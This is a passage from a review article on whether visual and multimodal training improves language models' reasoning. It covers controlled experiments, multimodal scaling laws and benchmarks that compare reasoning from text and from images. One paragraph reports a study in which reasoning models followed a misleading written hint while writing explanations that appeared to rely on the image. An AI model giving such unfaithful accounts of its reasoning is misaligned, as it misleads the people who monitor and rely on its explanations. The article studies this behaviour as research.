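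Vision-language models often get extra training on long inputs, which weakens that comparison. For example, *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes a final stage of training on long videos for the earlier Qwen2.5-VL. Buzeta and colleagues therefore built a small version of the task and trained their own 12-layer transformer on it.

Suppose the model reads "red circle, green triangle", then "the circle is item A, the triangle is item B", and has to name the item that goes with red. It must work out that red goes with the circle, and there are at least two ways to do so:

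- It can use position. Red is in the first pair, so the model looks up the shape in the first pair.
- It can use content. The model looks for the shape that goes with red, wherever it is in the list.

Both methods work on short lists, but the first fails on longer ones because a model trained on only eight pairs hasn't learned to find the seventeenth. A model trained on text alone relied almost entirely on position. It was perfect on lists of up to eight objects and averaged 37.2 percent on longer ones.

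Buzeta and colleagues then continued training the model on pictures of the coloured shapes instead of written descriptions. A red circle can be anywhere in a picture, so "the first pair" no longer reliably identifies it, and the model switched to matching by content. When they mixed written lists back in, again with at most eight objects, the model kept the new method. Its accuracy on longer written lists rose to an average of 69.5 percent over 12 runs with three different image encoders.

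Pictures also take up many more tokens than short written lists, so the model might simply have become used to longer inputs. To test this, Buzeta and colleagues inserted meaningless filler tokens between the pairs in the written lists. The text-only model reached 57.5 percent with filler, compared with 83.6 percent for the model with both filler and pictures.

The pictures clearly did something that the filler did not, but the filler alone produced nearly two-thirds as large a gain. Buzeta and colleagues ask whether suitably scrambled text could produce the full gain. The pictures helped because they had no fixed order, and the model learned nothing from them about the physical world that it needed for the task. This is real cross-modal transfer, but it gives little reason to think that the world's video can teach a model reasoning that text can't.

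Released models show a weaker form of the same change. Buzeta and colleagues measured how strongly three generations of Qwen models relied on content relative to position. In each generation, this ratio was higher in the vision-language version than in the text-only version, but the increase varied, from 1.82 to 2.46 in Qwen3 and only from 1.22 to 1.28 in Qwen2.5.

### Traces of vision in text-only reasoning

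Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, looked for signs that models use what they learned from images when no image is present. They averaged a model's internal vectors for text and for images, took the difference, and scaled it to length one. This gives a direction $v$ that separates the two. While the model answered a text-only question, they removed the part of each internal vector $h$ that lay along this direction:

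$$h \leftarrow h - (h^\top v)\,v$$

Removing selected vector directions from Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and image tokens in one shared vocabulary, lowered its accuracy by 27.6 points on following directions described in words and raised it by 5.6 points on evaluating logical expressions. Removing random vector directions did not have the same effect.

Zhang and colleagues then made the same kind of change to text-only models. LLaMA-7B lost only 2.0 points on the directions task, so Chameleon had apparently acquired this dependence through multimodal training. But text-only Qwen models already depended on such a direction for spatial tasks, and visual training strengthened it. Some structure that looks visual can therefore come from text, as the work on shared representations suggests. The experiment also measures what a model relies on, not how well it reasons. A model without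 that direction might have learned to follow directions just as well another way.

### Released models with and without vision

The earliest well-known comparison of this sort comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which lists results on 34 exams and coding tests for GPT-4 with and without vision. The two versions got the same result on 25. The version with vision did better on seven and worse on two.

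| Exam | With vision | Without vision |
|---|---|---|
| Bar exam (out of 400) | 298 | 298 |
| SAT Math (out of 800) | 700 | 690 |
| GRE Quantitative (out of 170) | 163 | 157 |
| GRE Verbal (out of 170) | 169 | 165 |
| AMC 10 mathematics contest (out of 150) | 30 | 36 |
| AMC 12 mathematics contest (out of 150) | 60 | 48 |

Some exam questions included images, which would help the version with vision for reasons unrelated to the transfer claim. That version did better on one mathematics contest and worse on the other, and its four-point difference on a test of reading and vocabulary is hard to attribute to vision, so much of the variation is probably noise. OpenAI also did not publish how it trained the model, so the table is a poor guide to how visual training affected GPT-4's reasoning.

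Two years later, the developers of the Qwen models published a more useful comparison of a text-only model and a multimodal one in *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Both models had 30 billion parameters and were trained on the same text, and neither had yet learned to follow instructions. The multimodal model did better on seven of 13 text tests, worse on five and the same on one. It averaged 71.1 percent, compared with 70.4 percent for the text-only model.

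Xu and colleagues conclude that visual and audio data brought no measurable gain in language ability, whereas text substantially improved performance on images and sound. They also say the models used exactly the same amount of computation, which is hard to reconcile with one of them having trained on extra data. However, the multimodal model gained 1.9 points on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, which is close to the 1.8 points that real images added over blank ones in *More Than Seeing*. Two single comparisons are weak evidence, but a small benefit for knowledge would be easy to miss in an average.

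Finished models seem to do slightly worse on text tasks after multimodal training. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) compares its larger model with what it calls a text-only counterpart, and the multimodal model scores lower on 10 of 12 text tests. Most of the gaps are small, such as 83.9 against 85.9 percent on GPQA, and the report describes the two models as on par. The largest gap is 5 points, on a test of reasoning over long documents.

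### Facts split between text, pictures and sound

A model could also benefit from vision when it answers, by using a picture as an additional source of facts. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this with simple logic puzzles in *Compose and Fuse*. A puzzle might give the fact that Bob is curious and the rule that curious people are purple, then ask which statement about Bob follows. The rules were always written, but the facts could be written, spoken or shown in plain diagrams. Four open models with 5.6 to 8 billion parameters each answered 1,000 four-option puzzles for every arrangement of the facts.

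| How the facts were spread over text, picture and sound | Accuracy (%) | Difference from text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Each held a different fact, and any one was enough | 98.7 | +1.7 |
| All three repeated the same fact | 90.7 | −5.7 |
| Each held one step of a chain, with the last step in text | 83.2 | −12.8 |
| One held the decisive fact and the others held distractions | 70.3 | −24.2 |
| Each held one of three facts that the answer required | 52.0 | −42.6 |

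Extra modalities helped only when they provided another complete way to reach the answer. Even when a picture and a recording just repeated a fact given in text, the models were less accurate than with the text alone. When the three sources contradicted each other, the models' answers often followed a modality other than the one they were most accurate with. Qwen2.5-Omni's answers most often matched the audio, although it was slightly more accurate with text.

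The models could recognize nearly all the facts in every form, and they reasoned well when everything was in writing, but they had difficulty doing both at once. Wang and colleagues got much better results by having the models first list the facts and then reason about them in a separate step, which in effect turns the puzzle into text. These models are small by current standards, and larger ones may combine sources better.

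Training can use the same strength in text. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to reason using text alone, and the model became better at reasoning about sound and video but worse at perceiving them. The paper recommends doing most of the reasoning training in text, then using a smaller amount of audio-visual data to repair perception.

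## How much visual data a model needs as it grows

The experiments so far used small models and mostly fixed amounts of visual data. A developer planning a much larger model needs to know whether to keep the same proportion of images or raise it. Researchers try to predict this with compute-optimal scaling laws, which they fit to many small training runs and then use to estimate the best model size and amount of data for a larger compute budget.

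### Finding the best model for a budget

Training computation is roughly $C = 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens, so for a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must train on less data. With $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, a developer could train a model with 500 million parameters on 200 billion tokens, one with 1 billion on 100 billion, or one with 10 billion on 10 billion. The lowest loss comes from a size somewhere in between, because a model that is too small can't make good use of all that data and one that is too large trains on too little.

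To find it, researchers train models of several sizes with the same computation and plot the loss of each against the logarithm of its size. The points form a rough U, and the bottom of a parabola through them gives the best size for that budget. They repeat this for several budgets, plot the best sizes against the budgets on logarithmic scales, and fit a straight line. Its slope is the exponent $a$ in

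$$N \propto C^{a}, \qquad D \propto C^{b}, \qquad a + b = 1$$

The exponents add up to 1 because the model and the data together always use the whole compute budget. If both are 0.5, a budget 100 times larger allows a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much data.

### Where the 51-fold figure comes from

Tong and colleagues fitted separate scaling laws for language and vision. Their visual loss scores a model's prediction of the image itself by measuring how well the model removes noise from the image's features. The table gives their exponents for models without a mixture of experts, and what those exponents imply for a budget 100 times larger.

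| | $a$ (model size) | $b$ (data) | Growth in model size | Growth in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.47 | 0.53 | 8.7 times | 11.5 times |
| Vision | 0.37 | 0.63 | 5.5 times | 18 times |

Since $C \propto N^{1/a}$, the optimal amount of data grows with model size as $N^{b/a}$, which is about $N^{1.13}$ for language and $N^{1.70}$ for vision. The optimal ratio of vision data to language data therefore grows as roughly $N^{0.57}$. Increasing a model from 1 billion parameters to 100 billion multiplies this ratio by $100^{0.57}$, or about 14, and increasing it from 1 billion to 1 trillion multiplies the ratio by about 51.

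These figures describe only how fast the need for data grows, so any estimate of the total has to assume a starting point. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1-billion-parameter model does best with 20 billion text tokens and 20 billion visual tokens. A 1-trillion-parameter model would then need about 48 trillion text tokens and 2,500 trillion visual tokens. At 256 tokens per frame and one frame per second, the world's video would easily supply the visual tokens, but training on them would take about $1.5 \times 10^{28}$ operations. That is more than a thousand times the computation used for Kimi K2.5, which Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) estimate at about $10^{25}$ operations in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* A single model's size must also serve both kinds of data. Tong and colleagues argue that if developers choose the size to suit language, they must either give the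 model too little visual data or train far more on text than they need to.

A mixture of experts narrows the gap. With 16 times as many experts as each token uses, the data exponents were 0.59 for language and 0.64 for vision. By the same calculation, the ratio of vision to language data would grow about 5-fold by 100 billion active parameters and 10-fold by 1 trillion. But the gap narrows almost entirely because the model needs more text, while its need for visual data stays about the same, so this does little to help a developer who is running out of text.

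The 51-fold figure is also fragile. If the true model-size exponent for vision were 0.40 instead of 0.37, it would drop to 13.

### Other researchers get very different exponents

A year earlier, *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) had found almost no gap between text and images. The team trained 457 models, mostly with 300 million to 4 billion parameters, on captioned images, illustrated web pages and plain text. For models without a vision encoder, the average exponents were 0.526 for model size and 0.473 for data, fairly close to the 0.46 and 0.54 that DeepMind had found for text alone in 2022. Ten times the computation lowered the average loss by about 11 percent, much as it had for GPT-3. The fitted law also predicted the loss of 8-billion-parameter models, which the team had left out of the fit, to within about 0.6 percent.

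Wu and colleagues found that, as computation increases, model size should grow faster than data for both text and multimodal loss. For text, the exponents were about 0.65 for model size and 0.35 for data. For multimodal data, the model-size exponent fell from 0.686 to 0.622 as they raised the ratio of multimodal to text tokens from 0.1 to 0.3. A larger share of multimodal data therefore shifted the best use of computation slightly towards more data, but much less than in Tong and colleagues' experiments.

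The last column of this table applies the earlier calculation to each pair of exponents. It shows the factor by which the ratio of visual (or multimodal) data to text would change as a model grows from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters. A factor below 1 means that text should grow faster.

| Models | $a$ for text | $a$ for visual or multimodal data | Growth in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, without experts | 0.47 | 0.37 | 51 |
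| Tong and colleagues, mixture of experts | 0.41 | 0.36 | 10 |
| Shukor and colleagues, captioned images | 0.525 | 0.520 | 1.1 |
| Wu and colleagues, ratio of 0.1 | about 0.65 | 0.686 | 0.6 |
| Wu and colleagues, ratio of 0.3 | about 0.65 | 0.622 | 1.6 |
| Chen and colleagues, with an encoder | 0.422 | 0.464 | 0.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, without an encoder | 0.427 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

This column extrapolates to models hundreds of times larger than those the researchers trained, so it is too unreliable for planning a 1-trillion-parameter model. It does show how much the answer depends on small differences in the exponents. One pair of exponents implies that visual data should grow 51 times faster than text, and another implies that text should grow more than 50 times faster than multimodal data.

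### Why the exponents differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers count as visual loss. Tong and colleagues compute it on the image, while the other three groups in the table compute it only on the accompanying text. Predicting a caption is partly a language task, so its exponents are unsurprisingly closer to those for text.

That can't be the whole explanation. In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models to predict both captions and images, with each image converted into codes from a fixed vocabulary. They found that model size and data should grow about equally for vision, just as for text. Predicting pictures therefore doesn't always require as much data as Tong and colleagues found. Predicting codes may scale differently from removing noise.

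The network's design also affects the model-size exponent. Chen and colleagues trained two families of models on the same data, one with a SigLIP 2 encoder and one that received raw image patches. Removing the encoder raised the exponent for multimodal data from 0.464 to 0.570 and barely changed the one for text. Without an encoder, the language model has to learn to process images itself, which takes more parameters. Wu and colleagues also used raw patches, which may partly explain their high multimodal exponents. Shukor and colleagues found a larger effect from switching to a mixture of experts, which lowered the average model-size exponent from 0.526 to 0.361.

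The mixture of data has a smaller effect. Shukor and colleagues trained 76 models on each of four mixtures, and the model-size exponent ranged from 0.518 to 0.582. It was lowest for the two mixtures with the most captioned images, which have a larger share of image tokens. This trend is in the same direction as the one Tong and colleagues found, but much weaker. Wu and colleagues also included illustrated web pages, which Tong and colleagues left out.

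But the exponents for plain text range from 0.41 to 0.65, and that spread can't be due to how anyone measured visual loss. Some of it comes from the fitting method. In *More Than Seeing*, the usual method gives text a model-size exponent of 0.649. A second method traces the lowest loss that any model reached at each budget, and it gives 0.578 from the same training runs. The two methods differ by 0.07, while vision and language differ by 0.10 in the results of Tong and colleagues. When Shukor and colleagues refitted their law 100 times on random resamples of their models, the model-size exponent had a standard deviation of 0.088.

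Comparisons within one set of experiments are more reliable, because errors in method should affect both sides similarly. Tong and colleagues' finding that vision needs more data than language and Chen and colleagues' finding about encoders both come from such comparisons, but neither shows how much visual data a much larger model will need.

### An encoder is visual data already paid for

None of these scaling laws includes the images used to pretrain the encoder, so a model with an encoder may appear to need less visual data than it does.

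Chen and colleagues measured this head start and found that, at the largest amount of computation they tested, a model without an encoder needed about 1.6 times as much computation to reach the same multimodal loss. Its loss was falling faster, however, and they predict that it would catch up at about $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations, roughly a thousandth of what they estimate was used to train Kimi K2.5. It would catch up earliest on science and mathematics questions, whose images are mostly text, symbols and simple diagrams, and much later on captioning photographs and reading text in images.

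The models without an encoder learned to use images rather suddenly. Their multimodal loss fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. Over the same period, the share of attention going to visual tokens in one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.22 to 0.65. Chen and colleagues suggest that this happens because the training loss is computed only on the words. In their account, the network can improve how it processes a picture only if it already uses the picture to predict the words, and at first it can get little useful information from the picture. Once some of that information becomes useful, the model attends to it more and learns faster. A small experiment that stops before the sharp drop would make visual data look nearly useless.

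### The price of matching a text-only model

Wu and colleagues' finding that mixed training takes 5 to 17 percent more computation than text-only training to reach the same text loss comes from a single formula, which describes text loss for every mixture:

$$L = E + \left(\frac{C_c(r)}{C_{\text{text}}}\right)^{\beta}$$

$r$ is the ratio of multimodal to text tokens, and $C_{\text{text}}$ is the computation used on text. $E$ and $\beta$ are the same for every mixture, so the mixtures differ only in $C_c(r)$. If adding multimodal data lowers $C_c$ by 5 percent, the model needs 5 percent less computation on text to reach the same loss, though it must also process the multimodal data.

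The next table sets the text-only budget at 100.

| Ratio of multimodal to text tokens | Spent on text | Spent on multimodal data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 95.2 | 9.5 | 104.7 |
| 0.2 | 91.5 | 18.3 | 109.8 |
| 0.3 | 89.9 | 27.0 | 116.9 |

Multimodal data helps the model predict text, but training on it takes more computation than it saves. At a ratio of 0.1, each unit of computation used on multimodal data saves about half a unit on text. Between 0.2 and 0.3, each further unit saves only about a fifth of a unit. These figures assume that developers choose the best model size for each compute budget, so a model of fixed size may not catch up.

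The savings are more likely to come from the captions and web pages in the multimodal data than from the images. In *More Than Seeing*, blanking out the images changed text loss by an average of only 0.006 percent.

### When modalities help each other and when they compete

The idea that text and other data might compete in small models and help each other in large ones goes back at least to a 2023 paper by Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*. They ran more than 250 experiments at Meta with seven kinds of data, including text, code, speech, images and molecules written as strings of symbols. Doubling a model's size removed about 23 percent of the prediction error caused by limited model size for code, 12 percent for text and 9 percent for images.

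For a model trained on equal amounts of two kinds of data, they proposed a formula that amounts to

$$L_{\text{joint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(L_1 + L_2) - S + A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}$$

The first term is the average loss of two separate models, and $S$ is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other. The last two terms measure competition between them, which shrinks as the model and the combined amount of data, $D$, grow. Once those two terms add up to less than $S$, one joint model is better than two separate ones. Aghajanyan and colleagues call that point the competition barrier.

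For speech and text, the formula predicted that crossing the barrier would take the least compute with 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. A model then trained with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens did cross it. This was an impressive prediction from experiments with at most 6.7 billion parameters, but it concerned speech, which is much closer to text than video is. The formula also averages the two losses, so a joint model can score better than separate models even if only one kind of data benefits.

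Khandelwal and colleagues revisited the question with 268 mixture-of-experts models of up to 8.3 billion parameters, measuring separately how each type of data affected the others. Text and vision interfered with each other, and vision interfered strongly with audio, while audio had almost no effect on either. They also tested whether developers can make up for a small collection of images by repeating it. Training five times on the same 5 billion visual tokens worked less well than training once on 15 billion different ones, and repetition helped little after about two passes. This limit matters more for well-captioned images than for raw video, which is plentiful.

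Whether visual data is paired with data from other modalities may matter as much as its quantity. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, trained small networks on pictures and recordings of digits. One task was to add a pictured digit to a spoken one and give the last digit of the sum, which is impossible from either alone. No number of unpaired pictures or recordings improved performance on this task. Even with pairs, the networks stayed at chance until they had seen several thousand. A scaling law that counts only the tokens of each modality would not predict this. These were small classification tasks, so the thresholds won't carry over to large models, but the result is a reason to doubt that uncaptioned video can teach a model to connect visual content with language.

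### What a lower loss leaves out

Tong and colleagues compare their models at $10^{21}$ operations, about a ten-thousandth of the estimate for Kimi K2.5. A trend that is linear across small models may stop being linear before that scale. Shukor and colleagues say it is an open question whether their scaling laws hold for extremely large models.

A data exponent of 0.63 means that when the compute budget grows, most of the increase should go to data if the aim is to predict images better. The scaling laws predict only loss, and a model can lower its loss on images by getting better at textures and shadows. They don't show whether predicting images better improves anything else, so the finding that image models are "data-hungry" is not in itself a reason to train a model on the world's video.

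Shukor and colleagues found that the designs with lower loss also scored higher on questions about images after fine-tuning, although the averages were close (46.8, 47.6 and 48.2 percent). That supports the visual-skill claim. Supporting the transfer claim would require a curve showing how reasoning on text-only problems improves as visual data grows, and none of these groups fitted one. Wu and colleagues came closest by measuring the gain on mazes and maps at six model sizes, but the gain was too uneven to extrapolate.

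## How well current models reason from what they see

Nearly all the leading models have had some training on images, so researchers can test directly whether they reason as well from a picture as from words. Ordinary visual questions are a poor test of this, because a model could answer wrongly if it misperceived the picture, reasoned badly, or found the question too hard. The cleanest test poses the same problem as text, as an image, and as both. The difficulty and the answer stay the same, so any difference in scores must come from how the problem is presented.

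### One problem in several forms

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *CrossMath*, a set of mathematical puzzles presented as text, as images, and as both together. They also drew the images in several styles, such as without borders or on a beige background, to check whether style affects the result. According to *A failure of Imagination*, the Qwen models they tested did best on the text-only puzzles, so adding a picture to a complete written puzzle did not help.

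In *MIRROR*, Ye, Qu and colleagues (2026) made a similar set, ODA-Data, from written mathematics problems. They had Gemini 3 Pro write code to draw a diagram for each problem, then removed from the text whatever the diagram showed. Qwen3-VL-4B solved 29.6 percent of the problems from the text alone, 10.5 percent from the diagram with a short question, and 26.8 percent from the full text and diagram together.

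That gap is misleading because Ye and colleagues selected about 2,000 problems on which the model almost always failed in one form but not in the other. On a random sample of unselected problems, the same model scored nearly as well from diagrams (35.4 percent) as from text (35.9 percent).

The selected problems still show that neither form is always better. Text worked best on 51 percent of them and the diagram on 38 percent. In one problem, the model had to find the smallest possible total distance from a moving point to four fixed points. It found the exact answer, $3\sqrt{2} + 2\sqrt{5}$, or about 8.71, when given the diagram, but when given the text it tried many positions for the point and estimated 8.74.

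Ye and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train copies of the model on either diagrams or written problems alone. Training on diagrams raised accuracy on the written versions of held-out problems from 32.9 to 41.1 percent, slightly more than training on written problems did (39.9 percent). But the diagrams came from written problems, so they contained nothing that text could not supply. The model probably got better at mathematics, and the form of the training problems made little difference.

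### When a page of text becomes a picture

The simplest way to change a problem's form is to take a picture of the text. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models this way on seven sets of questions. In one condition, the model first transcribed the image and then answered from its own transcript. The table gives some of the models' scores in percent.

| Test | Model | Text | Image of the text | Model's own transcript |
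|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 94.8 |
| | InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 87.9 |
| | InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 94.5 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 68.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.4 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 92.3 | 90.9 | 86.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.8 | 35.0 | 36.4 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 80.6 |

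Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63 points lower on school mathematics when the questions were images instead of text. It could read the images, since it scored 94.8 percent when given its own transcripts of them. Sun and colleagues found that it had stopped working through the problems, with answers averaging 32 characters for images and 617 for text. Across models, calculation errors made up a larger share of mistakes on images than on text, while the shares for faulty reasoning and wrong facts hardly changed.

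The weakness was also easy to fix. Sun and colleagues briefly trained the model on images of math problems, paired with its own correct solutions to the same problems given as text. Its score on problems shown as images rose from 30.7 to 92.7 percent. The model could already do the mathematics but had not learned to do it when the question was an image.

Other tests give quite different gaps for the same or similar models, so no single number describes how much worse models reason from images. GPT-5.2 lost less than 2 points in each of the image tests above, but *VISTA-Bench* (2026) reports a drop of 11.7 points for it and 1.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *VisTIRA* (2026) found a gap of 6 points for GPT-5 on mathematics problems. Part of the variation comes from how the text looks, since Sun and colleagues changed accuracy by up to 38 points just by changing the font. On questions about scientific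 papers, all five models they tested did better with images of the original pages than with plain text, perhaps because the models were trained on many documents.

### Answering from the words

When a question comes with both words and a picture, a model can often ignore the picture. Yao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Text-Vision Reasoning Imbalance in MLLMs*, studied how training encourages this. They tested ten models on geometry problems in two versions, a text-centred one whose words contained everything needed for the answer and a vision-centred one that gave some of that information only in the figure. All ten did better on the text-centred version. GPT-5 scored 94 percent on it and 80 percent on the vision-centred version, though on only 50 problems.

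They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. The table shows its accuracy on each version in percent.

| Training | Text-centred | Vision-centred | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.75 | 29.98 | 7.77 |
| Problems with complete text | 74.22 | 53.77 | 20.45 |
| Problems with some facts only in the figure | 63.42 | 60.40 | 3.02 |
| Complete text first, then facts only in the figure | 73.42 | 67.87 | 5.55 |

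Training on problems with complete text made the gap grow steadily. Yao and colleagues suggest that when the words already contain everything, a model can earn its reward without using the figure, so it gets little practice at doing so. The third row supports this, because the gap nearly closed once the model needed the figure. (The training in the last row also included an extra loss that pushed the model to answer as it would with the full text.)

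The gap widened because the model improved faster at reasoning from words, but it also got better at reasoning from figures. Its vision-centred accuracy rose by almost 24 points even when the text was complete. *X-Reasoner* (2025) likewise found that reasoning training on text alone improved performance on tasks with images.

Benchmarks can also reward guessing from the text. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) includes 100 puzzles with images, and two models, one of them GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 28 to 32 percent of them with the images withheld. Memorization doesn't seem to be the reason, since GPT-6.1 Sol did as well without images on puzzles posted after its training data ended. On the university-level mathematics problems in *MathSight* (2025), images helped less as the problems got harder, and strong models often did as well or better with text alone.

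Models also give too much weight to words that contradict a picture. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) put whole mathematics problems into images and added a written hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints consistently influenced the models' answers, although the image contained everything needed to solve the problem. Models trained to reason at length sometimes wrote explanations that seemed to rely on the image when the models were following the hint.

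But models do use pictures to solve some problems. In *FormalAnalyticGeo* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash solved 77.6 percent of problems about curves and coordinates with the diagram and 36.0 percent without it. GPT-5.2 dropped from 73.1 to 42.0 percent. The text may have left out facts that the diagram showed, so the problems may not have been equivalent without it, but the drops show that both models used the diagrams a great deal.

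### Humanity's First Exam

Most of these studies used models that newer ones have since overtaken. The best recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026). The paper introduces 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. About 58 percent of the questions include an image.

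Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and used six sampled answers to each question to estimate two kinds of score. The first is ordinary accuracy on a single try. The second is how often a model would answer every question in a family correctly four times over, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. Even a model with an independent 99 percent chance of getting each answer right would do this only 85 percent of the time.

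The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try but averaged 86 percent on the stricter measure. Every column of the table after the first uses the stricter measure.

| Model | Single try | All families | Mathematics and symbols | Reasoning and language | Space and position | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 96.0 | 83.7 | 85.6 | 81.7 |
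| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 97.5 | 83.7 | 73.1 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 74.3 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5 | 68.9 | 93.3 | 83.7 | 62.4 | 47.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7 | 49.7 | 70.8 | 81.5 | 33.4 | 30.5 |

Vision is the weakest category for every model here except GPT-6.2 Astra, which did slightly better on vision than on reasoning and language. The best model nearly always counts objects and reads signs correctly. Its remaining errors are consistent rather than random. Giving it four tries instead of one raised its chance of a correct answer only from 97.8 to 97.9 percent, so it got about a dozen questions wrong nearly every time.

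Kelly and colleagues used another model to classify the wrong answers from all 18 models, and it classified 73 percent as errors of visual perception. The largest groups were mistakes about position, direction or path (31 percent) and miscounted objects (23 percent). Many answers were close, such as a count off by one. Some perception errors are to be expected, since 58 percent of the questions have images. The two weakest models produced a third of all wrong answers, so the 73 percent figure doesn't describe the best models very well.

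Extra reasoning helped much less with vision than with symbols. When Kelly and colleagues switched Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort, its score rose from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematics and symbols, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on vision. Sun and colleagues found something different with pictures of text, where the model had all the information it needed and only had to work through the problem. If a model misperceives how many keys are in an overlapping pile, reasoning about them for longer doesn't help.

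The description "easy for people" also needs qualification. Four people tried each original question without tools, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of them got right. Even on those, people were right 90.8 percent of the time, below the best models' single-try scores. People and models differ more clearly in which subjects are hardest for them. On a larger set of candidate questions, people did best on vision (84 percent) and worst on mathematics and symbols (76 percent), while the order was reversed for the models. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, so the scores don't show how often models fail in everyday use.

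### What causes the weak perception

A vision encoder might fail to capture the details that a question depends on. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *CapGeo-Bench*, found that giving models a good written description of a geometric figure consistently and substantially improved their answers, so the models could do the reasoning but were missing information from the figure. The encoder could have lost that information, or the language model could have failed to use it. Sun and colleagues tested which was the case for pictures of text by training one part of Qwen3-VL-8B at a time. Training only the encoder raised the score on images to 85.3 percent, while training only the language model raised it to 92.7 percent, so the original encoder was already passing on enough information. Text is an easy case, however, and nobody has shown the same for overlapping keys.

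Too few image tokens could also be responsible, because an encoder that compresses a large picture into a few hundred tokens will lose small details. Sun and colleagues found that most models kept their accuracy on school science questions when the images were reduced to half their original resolution, but got much worse below that.

A small experiment in *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) also suggests that resolution is not the main problem. Models from three companies were given images of 15 by 15 grids and asked to copy out which cells were filled. They got 84 to 91 percent of cells right when text symbols marked the cells, but only 60 to 73 percent when the filled cells were plain black squares. Between 58 and 89 percent of the cells in each grid were empty, so a model could have done about as well on the black squares by calling every cell empty. Since a black square is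 no harder to see than a small symbol, the models had probably learned to read text in images very well but to locate other things much less well.

That suggests the gap comes from the training data. Yao and colleagues provide the strongest evidence because they changed the data and the gap shrank from 20 points to 3. This explanation also fits the "vision laziness" that the Meta and Oxford team found in models that had already trained on a lot of text. But the experiment by Yao and colleagues covered only small models and one kind of geometry problem, and better training data wouldn't help with details that the encoder has already lost.

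The last possibility is that pictures are inherently a worse starting point for reasoning than text. *TokenSwap* (2026) offers some support for this. It compares models' scores on written questions with their scores on versions that replace some of the text with images. Among open models without special training in reasoning, more training computation did little to narrow the gap between the two scores. Models with such training had smaller gaps, averaging about 10 points.

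There is more evidence against a fixed limit. InternVL3.5-8B scored the same on school mathematics in both forms, and a short round of training nearly closed the gap for Qwen3-VL-8B. Models are also improving quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 met the strict standard on 30.5 percent of the vision families in Humanity's First Exam, and Fable 5.2 on 62.4 percent. *SEAM* (2025) found that models agreed with each other less on images than on equivalent text, whereas one would expect a limit imposed by pictures to make different models fail in similar ways. Kelly and colleagues did find some shared failures. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong at least once, though they almost always answered the other three correctly.

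The best-supported explanation for the gap on problems with diagrams is that training rewards guessing from text. It is harder to tell whether the encoder or the training data causes errors in counting and locating objects, because Kelly and colleagues tested finished models and could not change either one.

### Why the failures cut both ways

People who think visual data is important can argue that today's models have not been trained in a way that makes them learn from it. If the models could ignore pictures during training, weak results from adding pictures are little evidence of what a model could learn by using them. Today's models also make mistakes about position and number that would be serious in a robot, however good they are at mathematics.

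But the same failures count against the idea that general intelligence has to be built on good perception. Gemini 4 Hydrogen met the strict standard on 93.3 percent of the mathematics and symbols families, but on only 47.9 percent of the vision families. Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that Kelly and colleagues reported Claude models miscounting objects. Reasoning in words and symbols evidently advanced a long way while perception lagged. Images may still have contributed something, because the experiment with yellow objects showed that a model can learn from images without being able to answer questions about them.

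Large improvements in vision have so far come without similar improvements in verbal reasoning. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the strict score on vision rose from 73.9 to 90.2 percent, while the score on reasoning and language stayed at 88.9 percent. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, vision rose by 32 points and reasoning and language by 2. Scores on mathematics and symbols also rose, by 6 and 12.5 points. These results are only weak evidence against the idea that better perception improves reasoning in general, because there are only 18 families on reasoning and language and developers change many things between versions.

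## What models trained on video alone can do

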